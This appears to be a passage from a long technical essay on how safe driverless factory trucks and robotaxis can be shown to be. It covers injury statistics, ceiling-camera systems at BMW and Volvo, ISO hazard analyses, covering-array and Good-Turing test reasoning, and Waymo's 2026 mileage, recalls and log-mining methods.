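In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) used a keyword search to find 1,076 claims, 64 of which involved mobile robots. In one, a worker reached under an AGV for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied severe injuries reported to OSHA. They call for collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities, and for more detailed accident reports.

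Investigated cases from the 2020s are no easier to trace. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also a death from natural causes in April 2023. A researcher looking for accidents involving driverless trucks has to guess which word the report used. The shortage of well-documented recent cases is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

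The records are improving. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has added a code for "autonomous or robotic system failure", starting with 2023 data. But someone coding the Washington death might reasonably decide that the system had not failed. The BLS *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual* (2023) also treats the new data as a break in the series, so comparisons with earlier years will be difficult.

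Even perfect records would contain few deaths. Seven deaths in 26 years is about 1.3 every five years. If the expected number doubled to 2.7, there would still be a 25 percent chance of seeing one or none in the next five years. Near misses, such as forks that come down just after a worker has moved away, would reveal a growing risk much sooner, but a census of deaths leaves them out.

The counts also don't show that driverless trucks are more dangerous than driven ones. Podkorytova and colleagues cite 614 US deaths in forklift accidents from 2011 to 2017. But driven forklifts are far more common, and a fair comparison would need the hours each kind of truck spends near people.

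### Sensors on the ceiling and along the route

Some plants put most of the sensors in the building instead of on the vehicle. BMW does this to move new cars away from the production line, a task that Wenning's group tried to solve with a front camera. Jung's *Pilot project* describes a trial that began at BMW's plant in Dingolfing, Germany, in July 2022. The trial's project manager called the car itself "more or less blind". Fixed lidars along the route locate the car and detect obstacles, and planning software sends it driving commands over a mobile link.

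The system later received CE certification, a declaration that it meets European safety requirements, and went into regular operation. BMW Group's *High-tech in production* describes a route of more than a kilometre from two assembly halls to the finishing area. The company planned to use the system for about 90 percent of the models built in Leipzig and to extend it to other plants. In the long term, it expects sensors on the cars to support the sensors along the route. Both accounts are press releases, and neither reports how often the system misses an obstacle or stops when nothing is in the way.

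Volvo's truck-making business has published more detail. In Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics*, six robots carry mufflers to an assembly line, sharing the floor with pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. (Another passage mentions three robots.) They make up to 130 trips of 150 m a day, or 19.5 km in total. The robots have no cameras or lidar, and the system works as follows:

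1. Fifteen ceiling cameras, most of them about 8 m up, cover the whole route.
2. Once a second, high-resolution images locate a printed marker on each robot. Between images, the robot estimates its position from the movement of its motors.
3. Ten times a second, a segmentation network labels smaller images as obstacle or free floor. The system combines the results into a map with cells of 5 by 5 cm.
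4. A central computer plans the robots' movements and sends them over Wi-Fi.
5. If a robot's short-range radar or bumper detects something, the robot brakes by itself.

Overhead cameras, like fixed sensors at blind corners, remove many of a truck's blind spots. They can also capture a raised load that is above a scanner's plane. Suppose a stack 2 m high has its far edge 5 m to the side of a camera. A kneeling worker 1 m tall would be completely hidden only within about 0.8 m of that edge. From a truck with a sensor 1.5 m up, the same worker could be hidden at any distance directly behind the stack.

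The Volvo system still misplaces raised objects because it maps every obstacle pixel as if it lay on the floor, the same assumption that misplaced raised loads in the simulated factory. With a camera 8 m up, an object 1 m above the floor and 4 m to the side appears at 4 × 8 / 7 ≈ 4.6 m, nearly 60 cm too far out. Brorsson and colleagues consider the effect modest because the cameras are so high. Where two cameras cover the same place, the map uses only one of them, usually the closer, so a second camera with a clear view behind the stack might add nothing.

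Unlike a safety scanner, the cameras also depend on a trained network, which has its own weaknesses. In the smaller images, each pixel covers roughly 2 cm of floor, so a narrow object may occupy only a few pixels. This makes the radar and bumper important, though they act only at close range.

Moving the sensors from the vehicles to the building adds other ways to fail. Brorsson and colleagues list occlusion, faulty sensors and limited coverage as problems for camera-based positioning. If the plant moves a machine or a storage area, engineers may have to rearrange the cameras and the network. Until they do, a new rack could block the cameras' view of part of the route, and the map should mark that part as unknown rather than free.

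Machinery can interfere with the radio link, and robots may lose time when they switch access points. If a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s starts to brake at 2 m/s² after 0.3 seconds without a command, it travels 1.6 m between the last command and stopping, even if the cameras detected a worker at once. A fault in the central computer can affect every vehicle, while a broken scanner on an ordinary truck affects only that truck.

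Workers had doubts about the Volvo robots too. Two months after the trial, the researchers questioned four assembly operators and four truck drivers, who as a group rated safety as unsatisfactory. The drivers especially had trouble noticing the robots and understanding their status, and operators worried that the robots might not detect forklifts. Eight people are too few to measure risk, but they worked close to the robots and could notice problems that don't appear in an injury record.

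Ceiling cameras could have shown the Washington worker walking up to the truck, but the raised forks and the truck might have hidden him once he was underneath. To keep the forks up, the software would have had to keep track of the fact that he had gone in and not yet come out.

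## Can corner cases be listed in advance?

Before a driverless vehicle goes into service, its engineers usually list what could go wrong, then design and test against each item. This should be easiest on a fenced site, where the operator decides who comes in and how fast the vehicles drive. Such limits are part of a vehicle's operational design domain, the places and conditions it must handle.

### Eight hazards in a delivery depot

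*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a prototype in which delivery vans drive themselves between drop-off lanes, washing bays, chargers and loading docks. Fixed lidars and cameras monitor the depot floor, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. Each van also has its own radar and camera so it can brake for nearby obstacles.

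The group took each function of the system and applied four guide words to it: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For the radio link, for example, "loss" means that no new path arrives, and "intermittent" means that it arrives late. They identified eight hazards:

- The van's own obstacle detection fails.
- Its brakes fail.
- It accelerates when it shouldn't.
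- The radio link drops out.
- The radio link is intermittent.
- The fixed sensors fail, so the central computer no longer detects obstacles.
- The computer makes a wrong prediction and sends a wrong path.
- The emergency stop is unavailable.

All eight lead to the same event, a collision with a pedestrian.

Pandey and colleagues rated these hazards with ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for faults. Each rating combines how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises and how well anyone could still prevent the harm. These three ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. Improving one of the three by one class generally lowers the result by one level. They then derived six safety goals and ranked them by the worst case.

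| What has to work | Slow, restricted access | Fast, restricted access | Fast, open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| Fixed sensors | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop | QM | A | C |
| The van's own obstacle detection | QM | QM | B |
| Brakes | QM | QM | B |
| Radio link | QM | QM | A |

"Slow" is below 10 mph (16 km/h) and "fast" is 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h). Keeping people out of the driving area lowers the level for the fixed sensors from C to A, even at the higher speeds. Pandey and colleagues therefore recommend starting with slow vans and restricted access.

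Parts of the analysis are doubtful. Automatic emergency braking needs both obstacle detection and brakes, so it can't make up for the loss of either. Yet the group rate the van's obstacle detection and brakes only level B, because they say emergency braking gives some control even without the fixed sensors. They also let a van drive on for up to three seconds without a signal. At 15 mph (24 km/h) it would travel 20 m in that time, twice the range of its own sensors, but they calculate 10 m. Outsiders can find mistakes like these once a list is public, which is a good reason to write one.

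The omissions are more serious. All eight hazards involve a failure or malfunction, and none describes sensors that work normally but still miss a worker kneeling beside a van. The group could have found this case with the guide word "less than intended", which applies to a detector that finds only standing people.

### Known or unknown, safe or unsafe

ISO 26262 covers only faults. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers vehicles that are dangerous even when every part works as designed. It attributes such dangers to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in what the engineers specified or in how well the sensors and software perform. A triggering condition is whatever exposes the gap. For example, a kneeling worker is a triggering condition for a detector trained only on standing people.

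The standard divides scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person stands in the aisle, and the truck stops | Area 2: the truck's camera places a raised load too far away |
| Unknown | Area 4: something nobody has thought of, but the truck would stop for it | Area 3: something nobody has thought of, and the truck would hit it |

Engineers start from the operational design domain, look for triggering conditions, and turn them into scenarios and then concrete tests, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025). When a test reveals an unknown danger, the case moves from area 3 to area 2, and then to area 1 once the engineers have dealt with it, according to Hodge, Paterson and Alexander's *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026).

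Engineers can test the cases in area 2 one by one, but for area 3 they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable without being able to name the cases. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for scenario-based testing, has an annex on random testing within set limits as a way to find unknown critical scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that ISO 21448 also requires monitoring after the vehicle enters service. ISO 21448 therefore doesn't rely on a complete list of cases.

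It leaves open who has to know about a danger for the danger to count as known. The manufacturer of the truck in the Washington bottling plant had told workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, so it presumably knew of the danger, but the man who died may not have.

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles, so it doesn't cover most driverless factory trucks. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. Another ISO draft, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, would extend the approach to that machinery. A factory can use the four areas without waiting for a standard that covers its trucks.

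### Scenarios that a computer can run

To repeat a test, engineers need an exact description of the situation. "A worker steps out from behind a stack" doesn't specify the worker's speed or the truck's distance. Bogdoll and colleagues use an ontology for this, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and how they can relate to each other. Their master ontology has 100 classes, such as vehicles, pedestrians, weather and actions, and 683 rules and connections. They produce a scenario in four steps:

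1. A person writes a short script that names the road users, the surroundings and the events.
2. A program turns the script into an ontology for that one scenario.
3. A second program converts this into OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format.
4. The driving simulator CARLA runs the file.

In one of their scenarios, dense fog appears as soon as the car has driven a set distance.

The relations in an ontology can matter as much as the objects. Koopman compares a person who rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker who holds up a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign, let the person cross and drive on, but it has to wait at the hand-held sign until the worker turns it to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a list of objects can't distinguish them. An ontology can, because it can also record whether the pole is fixed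 in the ground.

But an ontology doesn't specify which scenarios to write, so Bogdoll and colleagues had to think of each one themselves, drawing on the research literature, traffic videos and brainstorming sessions. They chose eight scenarios that cover every level of the corner-case taxonomy, including one in which a vending machine falls onto the road, and merged some of them to make two more. They could use only objects that were already in CARLA. Others can rerun and vary the scenarios.

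Hodge and colleagues use one language model to write obstacle layouts for a simulated robot and another to criticise them. These layouts led to more failed runs than random ones did. But small models can keep repeating a few themes, so the group had to show the model its recent scenarios and ask for something different.

### Sixteen million combinations

Hodge and colleagues think it is infeasible to list every corner case by hand, because hazards can depend on combinations of obstacles. An obstacle in one place may be dangerous only if other obstacles are in particular places too.

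Suppose a factory describes each situation by 12 conditions, such as lighting, posture and the height of the load, and each condition has four possible values. The number of combinations is

4¹² = 16,777,216.

Testing every combination of twelve conditions, each with four possible values, would take 32 years of running day and night at one minute per test. A thirteenth such condition would raise this to 128 years.

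Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests. It requires only that every pair of values from different conditions appears together at least once, for instance "dim light" with "kneeling" and "dim light" with "raised load". Twelve conditions form 66 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 1,056 combinations. Each test sets all 12 conditions, so it covers 66 combinations. A standard construction covers all 1,056 in 28 tests. At least 21 tests are necessary, because *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the minimum for seven conditions with four values each, and adding conditions cannot reduce it.

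The saving is even larger for yes-or-no conditions. A formula in software documentation by Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, gives the number of such conditions that N tests can cover:

k = (N − 1 choose N/2, rounded up).

Ten tests are enough for 126 conditions, and five are enough for four.

Pairwise testing is guaranteed to include a failure that takes one or two of the listed conditions, but not one that takes four. The death at the bottling plant, as investigators reconstructed it, took at least the four in this table. These five tests cover every pair:

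| Test | Forks raised | Worker at the forks, outside the sensor field | Plastic pulled out of the field | No emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The forks don't come down on anyone in any of these tests. They are already down in test 2, nobody is there in test 3, the plastic keeps the truck stopped in test 4, and the emergency stop does so in test 5. The danger would show up only in the missing row, the one with "yes" in every column.

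If 12 conditions can each take four values, there are 126,720 ways to pick four conditions and a value for each. A set of 28 tests can include at most 11 percent of these combinations. Engineers can instead use a larger set that covers them all. *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists a set of 4,295 tests that covers every combination of four for 12 conditions with six values each, and four values each would take fewer. A simulator can manage that many tests, though it is a lot for a real truck.

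Even so, in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, Bogdoll and colleagues point out that tables of conditions can produce unusual combinations but can't describe corner cases that depend on time. The Washington accident was one of these, since the worker had to be under the forks before the plastic came out. The tests will also leave out plastic wrap if nobody has thought to list it as a condition.

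### Estimating what a list lacks

A plant can estimate how incomplete its list is from its own records. Suppose its trucks have logged 1,000 stoppages, and 40 of them had a cause that appears only once in the log. The Good-Turing rule gives the chance that the next stoppage has a new cause as

causes seen exactly once / all stoppages = 40 / 1,000 = 4%.

The estimate works because any stoppage in the log can be treated as if it were the last one. Its cause would have been new if it appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 stoppages. If another 20 causes appeared exactly twice, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 6 percent.

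At 25 stoppages a day, 4 percent means about one new cause every day. The rule doesn't show how many causes are missing or how dangerous they are. The 4 percent could come from about 40 causes that each account for one stoppage in 1,000, or from thousands of much rarer ones.

The answer also depends on how finely the plant divides the causes of its stoppages. Staff who record every stoppage as "obstacle" will never log a new cause, while staff who note the exact size and position of every scrap of plastic will log a new one each time. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies Good-Turing reasoning to the data behind machine-learning systems and describes the same effect, in which finer divisions leave more categories poorly covered. It also proposes a stricter measure, the share of situations that fall into categories with fewer than a set number of examples, such as five.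 This suits training data because a detector learns little from a single example of a stroller. In a sample of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, the share was about 95 percent.

The rule assumes that stoppages are independent and that each cause is as likely in the future as it was in the past. Neither assumption quite holds in a factory. One badly wrapped delivery can cause ten stoppages in an afternoon, so a cause that would otherwise have appeared once appears ten times, and the estimate comes out too low. *Forking* (2026), a study of language models, applied the rule to text, where words are not independent, and its estimates were 86 to 94 percent of the true values. With an error of that size, an estimate of 4 percent would mean a true value of at most 4.7 percent.

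A change of layout can distort the estimate much more. Suppose the plant moves its packing line, and 30 of the next 200 stoppages have causes that appear only once and were not in the old log. Based on those 200 stoppages alone, the estimate is 15 percent. If staff add them to the old log, they get 70 out of 1,200, or about 6 percent, because most of the log describes the old layout. They should start a new log after each major change, though the first estimates from it will be rough.

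A log of stoppages also omits the cases where a truck should have stopped but didn't. It can even make a dangerous situation look familiar. Strips of plastic often set off alarms at the bottling plant, so the stoppage before the man's death would have appeared in a log as one with a known cause.

### A hundred kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

Dangerous surprises on public roads may have so many possible causes that finding and fixing them one at a time makes almost no difference. Koopman (2018) illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary fleets. Each meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and drives a billion miles (1.6 billion km) in testing. The last row of the table adds the Good-Turing estimate for each fleet.

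| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise in testing is new | Close to 0% | About 99% |

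In the heavy-tailed case, the fleet meets about 1,000 surprises in testing, nearly all of different kinds. The engineers fix them all, but the other 99,000 kinds remain, so the vehicles are only about 1 percent safer. Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a vehicle has to notice when it meets a surprise and stay safe anyway. He says simulations and closed test tracks don't avoid the problem, because they test only what somebody has thought of.

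Koopman chose these numbers as an illustration, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his 2018 slides. He is more confident in his recent essay, where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found that there are too many edge cases to catch. He takes their use of remote human assistants as an admission of this. Their use of assistants is some evidence for his view, but a company might also use them for a short list of known problems that are cheaper to hand to a person. A complete log of surprises would be better evidence, since the Good-Turing estimate differs so much between the two cases.

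Schmidt and colleagues argue that lists of examples don't scale and make classification subjective. They also object that such lists reflect what people find difficult. Results from the simulated factory give this objection some support, since raised loads caused longer runs of missed frames than mythical creatures did. However, the researchers who ran the simulation discovered this because they had included raised loads on their list.

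Those who defend lists also value them for repeatability. Engineers can tell whether a new version of the software is better than the old one if they test both on the same scenarios, but not if they test each in different traffic. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, German law requires developers to demonstrate the safety of highly automated vehicles with a catalogue of test scenarios. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a more systematic catalogue that combines operating conditions with 21 driving behaviours and gives each resulting family of scenarios pass/fail criteria. Engineers could label recorded drives in the same way to find combinations a fleet has never encountered, though the proposal leaves this for future work.

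### How much a fence helps

A restricted operational design domain can shorten a list enormously. If a factory keeps six of the 12 conditions constant, for example with even lighting, a dry floor and one walking speed for all trucks, the 16,777,216 combinations shrink to

4⁶ = 4,096.

At a minute each, these would take less than three days. Schmidt and colleagues' objection about scale is much weaker here than on a public road. The depot analysis also supports the defenders, because restricting speed and access reduced almost every requirement to ordinary quality management. Factories can remove hazards as well as list them. For example, a plant that switches to tear-proof wrap no longer needs to test for loose strips.

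But the shorter list is valid only while the restrictions hold. People and layouts are harder to control than lighting and speed. A new rack or a different product can create situations nobody tested, and employees still have to go inside the fence to clean sensors and clear jams. Most of the robot-related deaths in Layne's count happened during maintenance.

In factories, the defenders of listing corner cases in advance are therefore mostly right about objects, loads and driving conditions, where a careful list can cover most of what a truck will meet. Their case is much weaker for what people do around a stopped truck, which depends on habits, time pressure and the order of events. Pandey and colleagues' eight hazards don't include a worker who reaches under a stopped van to free something just before it drives on, though a depot with washing bays and loading docks will give people plenty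 of reasons to do this.

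## Can more driving, searching or simulation supply the missing cases?

People who list corner cases leave out the ones they don't think of, such as a worker reaching under a stopped van. Developers can look for missing cases by driving more or searching existing recordings, or they can create artificial cases. Driving a long enough distance without a collision is also evidence that collisions are rare.

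### What a clean record proves

If a vehicle has a chance p of a collision in any given kilometre, the chance that it drives n km without one is about e^(−np), by the same calculation as for rare events in datasets. This chance falls to 5 percent when

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if no events occur in n km, the true rate is below about 3/n per km with 95 percent confidence. If the rate were higher, a run of n km without an event would happen less than one time in 20. The upper bound rises to 4.7/n after one event, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

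*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to US road deaths, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles with human drivers. It calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive, and how long that would take 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h).

| What the driving should show | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
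| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion | 225 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The first row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The second row is optimistic, because even if the cars really were 20 percent safer, 5 billion miles would be enough to demonstrate it only half the time. An 80 percent chance of demonstrating it would take about 11 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The third row requires about 96 deaths.

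They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". But injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so by their figures, a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data. At its stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July.

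That still doesn't settle the question of deaths. Waymo's summary groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury, and at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. With so few expected, Waymo would need to have had no deaths to show even that it is no worse than human drivers.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95 percent reduction. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles put the rate below 7.8/271.3 = 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21.

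Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can repeat it because it uses crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. Some uncertainty remains because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it has obtained a police report that says so, and because it had to adjust the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Errors from these sources would have to be very large to erase a sevenfold margin.

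The margin is much less certain for individual cities. Three of them had no serious crashes at all, and the rule of three gives these upper limits:

| City | Million miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

A "100 percent reduction" in Atlanta therefore doesn't yet show that the cars there are safer than human drivers. The cars may well be as good in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, but that is an assumption about how the system copes with a new city.

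The record also applies only to the kind of driving it came from. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the fleet drives only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand. If a software update changes how the car drives, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version. At 4 million miles a week, a new version would need less than four weeks without a serious crash to beat the human benchmark of 0.21, but well over a year without a death to match the human death rate.

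### What the growing fleet met in 2026

By August 2026, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities. The cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Most of these situations caused few or no injuries, so crash rates barely reflect them.

On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while working on a permanent fix, kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

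Freeway work zones proved harder to deal with.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six cases, cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 16 | Waymo starts to install new software |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume |
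| October 1 to November 6 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes at least eight more times |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software again |
| November 11 | California bans Waymo's cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files another recall |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June and attributes the failures to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the eight later cases and says three more cars entered a coned-off freeway a few days after the November update. However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an incident with three cars to November 5, the day before the update. If this was the same incident, it isn't evidence that this second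 update failed, though the first evidently didn't solve the problem. California's DMV cited "recurring incursions" into work zones when it explained the ban, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

A second recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. The car had already seen the officer, so better memory would presumably have helped more than better recognition. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

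Waymo's cars also continued to have trouble with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let a car stop for a school bus and then drive on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The truck in Washington State had similarly stopped correctly and then restarted too soon. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

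CNN found hundreds of alleged incidents involving Waymo cars in government records, lawsuits, complaints and videos. Some cars blocked emergency crews, and others froze together during a citywide power cut, according to these allegations. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). Both accounts can be true, because a fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still make mistakes that hardly any human driver would make.

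A large fleet is a great advantage in finding unknown failures. Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles a week and entered closed lanes eight times in 37 days, or about once per 2.6 million miles on all roads. A single car driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12 years to cover that distance. Driving also showed that the June software was not good enough, a problem Waymo's earlier tests had apparently missed. But finding failures this way puts passengers and road workers at risk.

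These failures also show a weakness in the rule of three, which assumes that the miles are independent. The 13 work-zone entries in spring happened on only three days, because cars with the same software met the same cones and made the same mistake. A million miles driven by a thousand identical cars in one city in one week are less informative than a million miles spread over many cities and seasons.

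### A plant that needs 420 years

A factory can't rely on numbers like Waymo's. Volvo's six robots drive up to 19.5 km a day in total. To show fewer than one collision per million km, they would have to cover 3 million km without one, which takes

3,000,000 / 19.5 ≈ 154,000 days,

or about 420 years.

One year without a collision would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the plant should expect fewer than three a year. Pooling the records of 100 similar plants would cut the 420 years to about four. But plants differ in layout, floor and working habits, so a good average could hide one plant where workers regularly reach under the forks.

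Counting near misses is faster because they are more common. If a plant has 100 near misses for every collision, it can show in about four years that near misses happen less than once per 10,000 km. Any conclusion about collisions then depends on that ratio staying the same, and a change that makes near misses rarer may not reduce collisions in proportion.

### Searching six million miles of logs

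Most of what a fleet records is ordinary, and nobody can watch all of it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its logs for unusual scenes to build a public dataset for end-to-end driving, in which a single model plans a path from camera images.

The search began with recordings in which programs had already marked the objects, tracked them over time, predicted their movements and placed them on a map. Rules then picked out scenes in categories such as pedestrians, cyclists, construction and debris. One rule covered pedestrians who crossed while occlusion or bad weather made them hard to see. Others covered cyclists who lost control nearby, or animals, large boxes and broken glass in the car's path. For some unusual objects, the group searched the database with Google's Gemini model instead of rules.

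Xu and colleagues tested the search on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs:

| Stage | Miles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Kept by the automatic search | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| Kept by human reviewers (30% of those) | About 2,070 | 0.03% |

The search reduced about 256,000 hours of driving, at an average of 25 mph, to 276 hours. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, which total about 22 hours, although Xu and colleagues give its length as about 12 hours.

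The 0.03 percent share covers all kinds of unusual scene together and amounts to one mile in 3,100, or about four miles a year for someone who drives 12,000. But many individual cases, such as a person lying in the road at night, must be much rarer and could still be missing from a dataset of 4,021 segments.

Most of the rules also depend on the automatic labels, so they miss people the labelling program fails to detect. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 people kneeling near the car's path and the program detects 700 of them. A rule that selects pedestrians near the path can find at most those 700. Human reviewers check only what the rules keep, so they never see the other 300, which are the ones a developer needs most. A detector tested on the 700 would also seem better than it is.

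Labelling after the drive helps somewhat, since a program can use later images. If a kneeling person stands up and walks away, the program can follow the track back to when they were kneeling. A developer can also search for signs that don't depend on recognising the object, such as hard braking, a call for remote assistance or a cluster of lidar points without a label. Li and colleagues used a similar search for CODA, looking for lidar clusters that didn't match anything an ordinary detector had found.

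Checking a random sample of the rejected recordings would show how much the rules miss, but the sample has to be large. If people watched 3,000 rejected clips and found nothing unusual, the rule of three would put the share of unusual scenes among rejected clips below 0.1 percent. The search could still have missed up to three times as many scenes as the reviewers had confirmed. People would have to watch about 10,000 rejected clips without finding anything unusual to show that the search had missed fewer scenes than it found.

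Other searches depend on detectors too. *Corner Case Dataset for Autonomous Vehicle Testing Based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (2025) combines 78 km of driving in Changchun, China, with drone recordings and accident videos. For the driving and drone recordings, it gives each scene a score,

score = risk × rarity,

and keeps those above a threshold of 0.8. Risk depends on the shortest time to collision. It is 0.8 at one second, 0.55 at two seconds and zero from five seconds up. Rarity is a product in which each manoeuvre or condition with probability P contributes a factor of e^(1−P). At a time to collision of two seconds, a car that follows another (P = 0.9) in clear weather (P = 0.8) scores 0.74 and drops out. One that cuts in (P = 0.1) in rain (P = 0.2) scores 3.0.

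A strange object that the car passes safely scores zero, however rare it is, so the method finds dangerous traffic rather than unfamiliar things. In the drone and accident videos, a standard detector, YOLOv8, first has to find the road users. The finished dataset scores 2.78 times as high as common driving datasets, but this is expected because its driving and drone scenes were selected using the same score.

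Finding a type of case in the logs doesn't mean the car will handle it. Xu and colleagues' search rules, published in 2025, include flooded roads, road closures for construction and uniformed people directing traffic. In 2026, Waymo issued recalls over all three. These cases were already known, and Waymo had recordings of at least some of them. The car in the flood had even detected the water, but it didn't respond correctly.

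### Building, pasting and generating scenes

Simulation can produce a case that no vehicle has recorded. The oldest approach is to build the scene by hand, as Wenning's group did with its virtual factory hall. Artists model the hall, the people and the trucks in three dimensions, and a game engine calculates what a camera would record. The labels are free and contain no mistakes, and developers can change one condition at a time, for instance by lowering a load 10 cm in each run. But someone has to model every object and movement, which is why *IndustryNav* left out injured workers on the floor.

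Pasting an object cut from one image into a real recording takes less work and keeps the background real. The object has to be the right size for its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a worker 1.75 m tall and 20 m away should be 88 pixels high. If the program pastes the worker at 130 pixels but labels the distance as 20 m, the detector learns to misjudge distance, because a real worker 130 pixels high would be 13.5 m away. The object also needs a shadow, or a depth network may fail to detect it, as happened with the fridge and dog that van Dijk and de Croon pasted into images. For a vehicle with lidar, the program also has to add points on the object's surface and remove the points behind it.

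The newest approach is a generative world model, a network that learns from large amounts of video how scenes look and change. Given a starting scene and a series of actions, it generates what a camera might record next. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates lidar data as well as camera images, and engineers can control it in three ways:

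- They can change the car's own actions, for example to find out what would have happened if it had braked later.
- They can change the layout of the scene, including the positions of other road users.
- They can describe conditions such as weather in words.

The model can also turn dashcam or phone video into a simulation. Waymo has used it to simulate scenes with a tornado, an elephant, and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

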